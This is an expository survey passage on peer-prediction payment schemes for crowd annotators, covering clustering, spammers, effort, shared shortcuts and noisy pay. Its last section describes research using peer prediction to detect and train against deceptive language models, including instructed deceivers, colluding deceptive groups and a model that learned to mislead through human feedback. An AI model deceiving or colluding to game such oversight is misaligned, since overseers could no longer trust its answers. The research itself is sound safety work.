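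Agarwal and colleagues still see two advantages in the Dawid–Skene method. First, it doesn't require particular people to label the same items, because any member of a cluster can supply the cluster's label. Without the model, two representatives who each label a random fifth of 10,000 items will share only about 400. Second, it can make the learning error as small as the buyer likes. A single representative may differ from the rest of their cluster, and more labels from that person won't remove the difference.

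They recommend the Dawid–Skene method when there are few labels and it is hard to give people the same items. With five labels, a buyer who can get one member of each cluster to label the same few thousand items would probably do better without the model. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* describes another approach, which gives an approximate guarantee with a number of items that doesn't depend on the number of labels.

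Clustering is also expensive, because each annotator must label enough items for the buyer to assign that annotator to a cluster. If γ is 0.1, K²/γ² is 400 items per annotator for two labels and 2,500 for five. The typical worker in the crowds that Burrell and Paun and colleagues studied labeled far fewer. The scheme is better suited to a stable workforce than to people who label a few items and leave.

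### Spammers and contrarians

Clustering puts similar annotators together, so it can create a cluster of spammers or a cluster of contrarians. Either one violates the assumptions behind the Dawid–Skene estimates.

The estimator assumes that, in each cluster's average confusion matrix, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, since averaging over a cluster should offset the occasional member who is usually wrong. That reasoning works for groups formed at random, as in the method by Zhang and colleagues, but not for a cluster of people who are wrong in the same way.

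Suppose a contrarian cluster has the rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The estimator recovers both rows but swaps them, because it assigns each one to the class with its largest entry. The contrarians then look like careful annotators who are right 90 per cent of the time, so the buyer uses a table that rewards matching labels. If the classes are equally common, an honest contrarian and an honest careful annotator each lose 0.32 points per item when their reports are compared, instead of earning 0.32. The contrarian could earn 0.32 by reversing every report.

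With two labels, the Dawid–Skene version of the scheme therefore adds little. If every cluster meets the assumption, then every cluster is better than chance and all the tables reward exact matches, so the scheme pays in the same way as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which needs no clustering. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that, with two labels, the older rule will probably work for most reasonable differences between annotators. Separate tables are more useful with three or more labels, but the Dawid–Skene method then needs far more data.

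The contrarian problem has at least two possible solutions. The buyer could estimate the tables without the model, because a delta matrix depends only on how often labels occur together and does not require naming the true classes. The buyer could also include a trusted cluster in every group of three and name the classes by that cluster's rows. The decomposition shows which rows of the three clusters belong to the same class, so the contrarians' rows would then get the right names.

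The average matrix of a spammer cluster has identical rows. These make the table that the estimator has to invert singular, so the estimates for the other two clusters in the group fail as well. Spammers can also spoil the clustering. The proof that step 2 finds the right clusters assumes that members of different clusters can be distinguished by comparing them with any third annotator. A spammer can't serve as that third annotator, because a spammer's delta matrix with anybody is zero. The buyer should therefore check that the reference annotators are informative instead of choosing them at random.

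### The test on eight datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well real annotators fit into clusters, using eight existing sets of crowd labels:

| Task | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how suitable websites are for different audiences | 269 | 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | 83 | 2 |
| Checking websites for copyright infringement | 10 | 3 |
| Identifying breeds of dog | 109 | 4 |
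| Classifying facial expressions | 27 | 4 |
| Judging the relevance of search results | 766 | 4 |
| Deciding whether a worker's response was spam | 150 | 2 |
| Deciding whether a waterbird is a duck | 53 | 2 |

They grouped the annotators into clusters, using 5 to 15 clusters for every 100 annotators. For each annotator, they calculated how much less honest reports would be paid under the cluster tables than under the ideal tables. With 15 clusters for every 100 annotators, the average shortfall was less than 20 per cent of expected pay and less than 5 per cent of the maximum possible pay. It didn't seem to depend much on the number of annotators.

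This shortfall is an upper limit on what an annotator could gain by lying, and the real gain may be much smaller. For example, suppose a buyer puts equal numbers of experts and novices from the monkey example into one cluster. Everyone then gets the lenient table, and an expert earns about 0.05 points per item less than under the ideal tables. But the expert can't recover the difference by lying, because honest reporting still pays as much as any other strategy under the lenient table.

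The results are averages over annotators, while the theorem's guarantee is meant to hold for each one. Even with an average shortfall below 20 per cent, a few annotators could still have a strong incentive to misreport, probably those who fit badly into any cluster.

The test was also easier than the task a buyer would face. Agarwal and colleagues calculated each annotator's confusion matrix from known answers and clustered the matrices with k-means++, a standard algorithm. The clustering method in their theorems uses only the reports. They ran k-means++ from 20 random starting points and kept the best result, which in the 2017 version was the one with the smallest incentive error. A buyer without known answers could not calculate that error.

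They also tried a measure of distance designed for the problem. It compares two confusion matrices row by row and gives more weight to common classes:

distance = Σₖ ρₖ Σₗ |Cᵖ(k, l) − Cᵠ(k, l)|

The clustering error is at most four times the largest distance between two members of the same cluster. This distance measure gave somewhat smaller errors than Euclidean distance. Computing it requires the prevalences, which the buyer could estimate from a small number of known answers.

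The test didn't measure the learning error, because annotators in these datasets shared too few items. That error could be large. For the search results, setting the number of clusters at 15 per cent of the 766 annotators gives about 115 clusters, with fewer than seven people in each on average. With four possible labels and a target error of 0.1, K⁷/e² is about 1.6 million labels per cluster, or roughly 250,000 per person. The test therefore shows that small clusters of similar annotators exist, but it doesn't show that a buyer could estimate the right tables for them.

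The calculation used the Dawid–Skene formula for the delta matrices, so it assumed that annotators' errors were independent given the true label. If annotators share mistakes, the true signs may differ from those in the test. Nobody earned money under the scheme, so the results can't show whether annotators would understand the payments or work harder because of them.

### What Agarwal and colleagues proposed next

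Agarwal and colleagues left open whether a scheme could need similarly little data without clustering. Kong's determinant payments largely resolve this in theory, since they need only 2K shared items and no score tables.

Two later papers show that there is little room to improve on this. Both consider schemes in which annotators cannot raise their average pay by misreporting each item independently, and in which unrelated reports earn zero. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that, with two labels, three shared items are too few for any such scheme. With four or five items, the squared determinant is the only measure that works, apart from rescaling, and with six there are others. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that the minimum is 2K items for any number of labels K.

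The determinant scheme pays nothing on average for some useful work. Suppose an annotator recognises every leopard but can only guess between monkeys and apes. Two rows of the annotator's joint table with an expert are then identical, so the determinant and the average payment are both zero. Correlated agreement would pay 0.444 points per item for the same work. Kong proves that every scheme with a fixed number of items fails to reward some useful work on average when both annotators use the same three or more labels. If one annotator gives five-star ratings and the other only says yes or no, the one with more labels must earn zero on average whatever the reports are.

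Aznag and colleagues avoid the gap by letting the number of items vary at random. One of their measures needs fewer than three items on average, for any number of labels, and always pays less when misreporting makes a report less informative about the peer's. A particular payment may still require many more items than the average.

An annotator may see the whole batch before reporting, as a student grading a pile of essays would. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty is still a best response under the determinant scheme if the peers treat each item separately. If the peers also adapt their reports to the whole batch, honesty is no longer always dominant, and the scheme is no longer informed truthful.

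Agarwal and colleagues also wanted to combine peer prediction with the best methods for inferring true labels and for deciding who should label what on a limited budget. These aims may conflict with their guarantee. If a buyer sends difficult items to the best annotators, those annotators can guess fairly well who their peers are, but the proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to be a peer.

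They also proposed allowing for different kinds of items, because the scheme assumes that all items look alike before anyone examines them. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) drops that assumption but treats the annotators as alike.

The 2020 version adds the idea of clustering annotators by characteristics the buyer can observe, such as demographics or reputation scores. This could greatly reduce the number of labels needed for clustering if people with similar characteristics label similarly. But two people who submitted identical labels might then earn different amounts because of their age or country. Agarwal and colleagues also called for a test in a real application, such as marketing surveys.

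## Unsolved problems in joining payment, effort and aggregation

Agarwal and colleagues use the same reports to estimate annotators' confusion matrices and set their pay, but they assume that pay does not change an annotator's matrix. A buyer who wants one system that motivates annotators, pays them fairly and infers the right labels still faces at least five problems. Papers from 2025 and 2026 partly solve some of these problems, but none discussed here solves any of them completely.

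### Effort changes the confusion matrix

Suppose two classes are equally common, and an annotator who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, is right with probability 0.5 + 0.4e. The effort costs the annotator c × e cents per item, and the buyer pays s cents per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. By the delta formula, if the annotator's peer is right 90 per cent of the time, effort is worthwhile when 0.32s is more than c. If the peer is right 60 per cent of the time, effort is worthwhile only when 0.08s is more than c, and if the peer guesses, it is never worthwhile.

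The peer faces the same choice. If the peer puts in effort f, the annotator earns 0.32s × e × f on average. With s at five cents and c at one cent, effort pays only if f is above 0.625, which is when the peer is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Annotators who expect that of their peers do best by working as hard as they can, and those who expect less do best by guessing without looking at the items. The same pay can therefore produce a crowd that is right 90 per cent of the time or a crowd of guessers, and matrices estimated from one crowd would not describe the other.

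The buyer's problem is to choose a payment rule and an aggregation method together to minimize the combined cost of wrong labels and pay. Each annotator's confusion matrix is an unknown function of effort, which depends on the payment rule.

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, solve a version of this problem for numerical estimates. Each worker estimates the value of an unknown function at one point. The estimate is right on average, and its variance falls with effort. The buyer fits the function to the other workers' estimates, predicts the value at this worker's point, and pays

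fixed amount − d × (worker's estimate − prediction)²

Suppose effort worth e cents gives a variance of 1/e, and the buyer wants two cents' worth. The right penalty is d = 4. An extra 0.01 cents of effort then lowers the variance by about 0.0025 and the expected penalty by about 0.01 cents, so the worker has no reason to do more or less. The buyer sets the fixed amount so that average pay just covers the effort. Cai and colleagues prove that the buyer's total cost is then as low as if the buyer could dictate everyone's effort.

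This works because the expected squared difference is the worker's own variance plus the variance of the prediction. If the others are lazy, the worker earns less, but the reward for extra effort stays the same. In the labelling example, the two annotators' efforts are multiplied instead of added, so a lazy peer reduces the reward for effort. The scheme also requires the buyer to know how each worker's variance depends on effort.

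A buyer who doesn't know this could try to learn it. For their cost comparison, Zhang and colleagues simulate scores at the desired effort and at a slightly lower one, then set the pay so that the gain from the last bit of effort equals its cost. But they assume that the confusion matrix and the cost of effort are known, and they check only that a worker can't gain from small changes in effort.

A real buyer would have to vary the pay and refit the Dawid–Skene model to each batch. In the example, nobody works for less than about 3.1 cents per point, but above that level full effort and no effort are both possible. If annotators guess in a trial at five cents, the pay may still be high enough, and they may be guessing only because they expect each other to. Annotators who expect more batches could also hold back at low pay to persuade the buyer to raise it.

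Recent schemes often avoid the question by simplifying effort. Witt and colleagues (2026), for example, assume that participants either make an effort on a task or make none. A full solution for class labels would have to make effort worthwhile for each annotator whatever the others do, without the buyer knowing in advance how effort affects accuracy or what it costs.

### One set of reports for estimates, pay and labels

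A report can affect an annotator's pay directly, because the buyer scores it, and indirectly, because the buyer uses it to estimate the scoring rule's parameters. A payment scheme must make honesty the best choice given both effects, and the estimates must still produce accurate labels. Under correlated agreement, annotators cannot gain from the indirect effect because no score table pays them more than honesty earns under the correct table. Pay based on labels inferred by the Dawid–Skene model lacks this guarantee.

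One remedy is to score each annotator with estimates made only from other people's reports. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, do this for two classes. They start with a score S(a, k) that the buyer would pay for report a if the true class were known to be k. The buyer has only a peer's report, which is wrong with probability e₁ when the true class is 1 and e₂ when it is 2. If the peer reports class 1, the annotator gets

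[(1 − e₂) S(a, 1) − e₁ S(a, 2)] / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

and the formula for a report of class 2 swaps the 1s and 2s. Averaged over the peer's errors, this equals the score that the annotator would have earned against the true label.

For example, suppose S is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and the peer is wrong 20 per cent of the time on both classes. The annotator earns 1.33 points if the two reports match and loses 0.33 if they don't. On average, the annotator earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 point for a correct label and zero for a wrong one.

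The correction also makes the incentive to work independent of the peer's accuracy. In the earlier example, working is now worthwhile if 0.4s is more than c, whether the peer is right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. But pay is much noisier with a weak peer. A match with the 60 per cent peer earns 3 points and a mismatch loses 2, while a match with the 90 per cent peer earns 1.125 and a mismatch loses 0.125. A careful annotator would have to label about 26 times as many items with the weaker peer for average pay to be equally predictable.

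When one class is rare, S has to give more weight to that class's labels. One way is to pay 1 divided by the prevalence of the class for each correct label. An annotator's average pay is then one point more than their diagonal score, so honest reporting again pays more than always reporting class 1.

To estimate the error rates, Liu and Chen give each item to three randomly chosen annotators. For each annotator they want to pay, they use the others' reports to measure how often a single report is class 1, how often two reports on the same item are both class 1, and how often three are all class 1. If the classes are not equally common and the buyer knows which is more common, these three rates determine the prevalence and the crowd's average error rates.

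With enough items and annotators, honesty is an annotator's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports contain some information and each annotator uses one strategy for all their items. If the others all report class 1, the estimated error rates add up to 1 and the rule pays nothing. If they all swap the labels, the estimated error rates add up to more than 1, and the formula in effect swaps the labels back. Liu and Chen report that, on seven datasets of human judgements, these scores ranked reports much as scores based on the true answers did.

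With two classes and plenty of data, this largely solves the problem of annotators influencing their own scoring rule. It makes little use of aggregation, though, because each annotator's pay depends on a single peer's report. The buyer could instead compare each annotator's report with a label inferred from all the others' reports. If three others are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which would make the pay less noisy.

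The buyer would then need to know how often the inferred label is wrong, and the Dawid–Skene model can badly underestimate this. In the earlier example of an annotator who copied another, the fitted model gave every label a probability close to one, although 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. If the estimated error rate is zero, the correction has no effect and the rule pays people for matching the copied labels. There is still no proof that covers honesty and the accuracy of the inferred labels together, for a finite batch and more than two classes.

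### Items that differ, and shortcuts that annotators share

Many schemes that pay annotators by comparing their answers reward them for agreeing more often on the same item than on different items. Annotators can therefore earn money by reporting any visible difference between items, even if the buyer learns nothing new from it.

Suppose annotators answer questions about restaurants. The answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time for half the questions, such as whether there is a toilet, and 10 per cent of the time for the other half, such as whether there is a swimming pool. Two people who always give the usual answer to a question match on every shared item and on half of all pairs of different items, so each earns 0.5 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two people who check and are right 90 per cent of the time earn only 0.32 each.

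The buyer can fix the problem in this example by taking the deduction from other questions of the same kind. Annotators who give the usual answers then earn nothing, and careful annotators earn 0.115 points. This requires the buyer to know which kind each question is and to have enough questions of each kind.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* keeps the mixture of questions but gives each question its own score table. It subtracts the average chance of each pair of answers over the questions used for deductions. In its example with three questions, honest people lose about 0.08 points on average under the unmodified rule, while someone who always answers "no" while their peer is honest earns about 0.15. With the new tables, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and always giving the same answer pays strictly less, under mild conditions on the tables.

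The proof applies only if people use the same strategy for every question, so it doesn't cover people who say "yes" to the toilet question and "no" to the pool question. In the restaurant example, the new tables would pay 0.75 points for the usual answers and 0.48 for honest ones. Mandal and colleagues leave strategies that vary by question to future work.

The scheme was tested in simulations based on answers from a mapping platform, with about 20,900 combinations of region, type of business and question. When 80 per cent of people were honest and the rest all said "yes", all said "no" or answered at random, honesty earned more in all 204 pairs of region and business type. Two older schemes sometimes paid more for a dishonest strategy.

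If the buyer must estimate the tables, the number of annotators needed per question is roughly the number of possible answers divided by the square of the allowed error, ignoring constants and logarithms. For yes-or-no questions and an error of 0.1, that is 200 annotators. If the buyer can pool 100 questions of the same type, the number per question falls to 20. The scheme also assumes that all annotators are alike. Mandal and colleagues leave for future work the case where annotators differ as well as items, and a version for Dawid–Skene models.

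Another approach uses the contents of the items. Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, train a classifier on other people's labels and pay each annotator by comparing their label with the classifier's prediction, correcting for errors in the training labels. Most items then need only one annotator. The classifier must be better than chance overall and no worse than chance on either class. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if there is enough data, but everyone giving the same label or everyone swapping the labels is not.

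But the classifier can also learn a shortcut. Suppose the annotators all report whether a photograph is bright, and bright photographs are as common as photographs in class 1. The reports always match each other and contain the right proportion of each class, so Liu and Chen's equations give an estimated error rate of zero. The classifier learns to recognise brightness, and everyone earns the highest pay. Their proofs don't cover this case because Liu and Chen assume that a report depends only on the label an annotator perceives.

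The Dawid–Skene model has the same weakness. Suppose two classes are equally common and brightness matches the true class on 70 per cent of items. Seven annotators report brightness, and three careful ones are right 90 per cent of the time. EM started from the vote shares treats brightness as the true class, so it estimates that the seven are 100 per cent accurate and the careful annotators 66 per cent. Modelling item difficulty wouldn't help much, because the seven agree on every item, which makes every item look easy.

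Reporting brightness can earn more than careful work even when most people are careful. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two people who report brightness earn 0.5 points each, two careful people earn 0.32 each, and a mixed pair earn 0.16 each. In a group of ten, if three of the other nine report brightness, the tenth earns more by doing the same, even before counting the effort saved. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) cites an experiment which found that people were willing and able to coordinate on uninformative reports.

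Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), prove that when annotators can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe, peer prediction can't rule out equilibria in which they don't evaluate the items carefully. They also show that paying only for agreement with a trusted evaluator on a few checked items can require fewer checks than combining those checks with peer prediction.

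In the example, suppose the evaluator checks 5 per cent of items and careful work costs an annotator one cent per item. Careful work raises accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, so the bonus for each correct answer on a checked item must be more than 1/(0.05 × 0.2) = 100 cents. If the buyer also pays five cents per point for peer comparisons on the other items, and everyone else reports brightness, an annotator who works carefully loses another 1.6 cents per item in pay. The bonus must then be more than about 260 cents.

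The remaining problem is to make careful work pay more than every shortcut, including those the buyer hasn't thought of, while checking as few items as possible. One option is to change a feature that a shortcut might rely on, as Shin and Sala do when they alter the length or format of answers to test language-model judges. An annotator who changes a label when the buyer brightens a photograph is probably not looking at its subject. But this only tests the features the buyer chooses to change.

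### Sending items to the best annotators

Once the buyer has estimated the confusion matrices, it makes sense to send hard items to the best annotators and to ask for more labels when the first ones disagree. But Agarwal and colleagues' proof requires every annotator to be equally likely to be chosen as a peer, and Liu and Chen assign items and choose the reference report at random. The difficulty is keeping honest effort worthwhile when the choice of annotators depends on the item and on earlier labels.

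Asking for an extra label can remove the incentive to work carefully. Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a photograph is clean, so the buyer asks a third and pays that person for matching one of the first two, chosen at random. Either answer matches exactly one of them, so the third annotator has a 50 per cent chance of being paid whether they work carefully or guess. This happens on the items where the buyer most needs a good label.

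Grouping annotators by skill also changes their pay. If half the crowd are experts, who are right 90 per cent of the time, and half are novices, who are right 60 per cent, an expert paired with a random peer earns an average of 0.20 points per item and a novice earns 0.05. If the buyer gives the two groups separate items, experts earn 0.32 and novices 0.02. A novice may then stop examining the items, and a skilled newcomer grouped with the novices earns much less than the experts do for the same work.

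For numerical estimates, a buyer can choose which worker estimates which point and still give each worker the right incentive. Cai and colleagues consider a buyer with a fixed list of points to estimate. For each worker and point, the buyer calculates the lowest possible sum of effort and statistical error, then uses a standard matching algorithm to find the assignment with the lowest total. The payment rule still works because a worker's reward for effort doesn't depend on who else the buyer hires. However, this method requires the buyer to know every worker's skill in advance.

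The buyer could ask annotators how good they are, but annotators may exaggerate to get better work. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies how to get honest answers with few checks. Penalising people whose results fall short of their claims fails when the checks are noisy, because an honest person may score badly by chance. One of the paper's scoring rules pays 2sx − x² for a claim of x and a measured result of s. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time earns 0.64 on average by claiming 0.8 and 0.63 by claiming 0.9. Random noise in the check doesn't change these averages. The penalty for exaggerating is small, though, so the buyer would have to scale it up if being classed as an expert brought much better work.

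A simple compromise is to choose a tenth of the items at random, assign those to annotators by lottery, base pay only on them, and assign the rest efficiently. The buyer would have to pay ten times as much per point to give the same incentive. Annotators also mustn't be able to tell which items count. Hiding this may be hard if experts get mostly difficult items, because an easy item is then likely to be a paid one. A satisfactory theory would show how many randomly assigned items a buyer needs and how much accuracy is lost by not sending those items to the best annotators.

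### Pay that is noisy or unequal for equal work

Most schemes' guarantees are about average pay, but annotators receive what their own batch earns. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that, for a student, an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F is not the same as a B. They call a scheme's ability to reward people according to the quality of their reports its measurement integrity. Depending on the purpose, the buyer may only need payments that separate above-average annotators from the rest, or may need them to rank everybody or show how much better one annotator is than another.

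The usual defence against blind agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction, makes it harder to reliably pay better annotators more. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and two annotators label 50 items each, one with 90 per cent accuracy and the other with 75 per cent. The buyer compares their labels with those of peers who are right 90 per cent of the time. If the buyer pays for simple agreement, the worse annotator earns more about 6 per cent of the time. With the deduction, using a fresh pair of other labels each time, the added noise raises this to about 16 per cent.

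Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar trade-off when they tested schemes for paying peer graders, using simulations and four semesters of real grading data. The schemes that measured quality best were very vulnerable to strategic reports. Most of the published schemes measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and their theoretical guarantees were only loosely related to how well they resisted manipulation. Adding a realistic statistical model of the graders made some schemes better at both measuring quality and resisting manipulation. This is some of the best evidence that aggregation models and payment rules should be designed together, though the simulated graders used fixed strategies and didn't learn from experience.

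Burrell and Schoenebeck also disagree with Goel and Faltings about what fairness requires. Goel and Faltings want each person's average pay to be proportional to their accuracy and unaffected by other people's reports, which no peer comparison can achieve exactly. Burrell and Schoenebeck reply that a scheme can use other people's reports and still rank annotators reliably. A careful annotator who earns 0.32 points when compared with a careful peer and 0.08 when compared with a careless one has a fair complaint, but comparing everyone with many peers would reduce the difference in pay between people who did equal work.

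Better estimators can reduce some of the noise without changing the incentives. Kong's determinant rule splits the shared items into two groups, and the split can affect pay. Suppose two annotators agree on four items, two from each class. The annotators earn a point if each group contains one item from each class, but nothing if each group contains only one class. Aznag and colleagues derive a version for two classes that doesn't depend on the order of the items and always pays two-thirds of a point in this example. They prove it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator of Kong's measure that uses a fixed number of items. Letting the number of items vary can reduce the variance further.

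Another way to compare schemes is by sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that sensitivity and measurement integrity correspond one to one, so a scheme that measures quality better can also motivate effort more cheaply. For two classes, their enforced agreement combines high sensitivity with a strong guarantee of honesty. For more classes, the buyer still lacks a scheme that matches it on both. Proposals for such a scheme should report the probability that a better annotator earns more in a batch of realistic size, which in online courses may be only three to six submissions per student for each assignment.

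### Peer prediction for language models

Developers face the same problem when no person or model can reliably check a language model's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train such models. Several models answer a question in free text, and a separate model, called the expert, measures how much one model's answer helps it to predict another's. The first model's score is

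log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the answer raises the probability of the other answer from 0.2 to 0.4, it earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, it loses the same amount. The expert doesn't have to know whether either answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known result that if all the models share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how their answers are related, it is an equilibrium for all of them to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. They consider this assumption unrealistic because people have different experiences and models may have different training data.

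Their new theorem allows the priors to differ, provided that the answering models and the experts draw them independently from the same population. It needs two limits. I₀ bounds how much one answer can change the log probability of another, and L₀ bounds how much two priors can disagree about the log probability of an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by departing from honesty if the number of answering models and the number of experts are both at least

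(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ)

where A is the number of possible answers. The theorem uses a slightly modified score that combines the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

With I₀ and L₀ both equal to 1, ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 answering models and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the requirement rises to about 1.6 million of each, and the two limits would probably be larger too. Most of the experiments used a handful of models and one expert, so in those experiments we have to judge the method by its results, not by the theorem.

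Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score, using scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The trained model recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than when the training used the judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters.

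Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from copies that were instructed to deceive. The scores worked better when the expert was much weaker than the models it evaluated, including when it was less than a hundredth of their size. Language models that judged the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it is given, and a misleading answer therefore does more damage to its predictions. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

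The results vary a lot between models. Across 36 combinations of expert and answering model, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 44 to 81 per cent of questions. The correlation between the score and whether an answer was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. When the larger model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. After averaging by subject, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

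Shared strategies are a problem here too. With four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when only one model was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models mostly still scored higher. The theorem covers only models that deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. Models that make the same mistakes without coordinating could also help predict one another's wrong answers.

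The choice of expert matters because a larger expert can reverse the ranking. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and choosing the one that works best. That is easy for school mathematics, but an expert that does well there may not do well on questions too hard for anyone to check.
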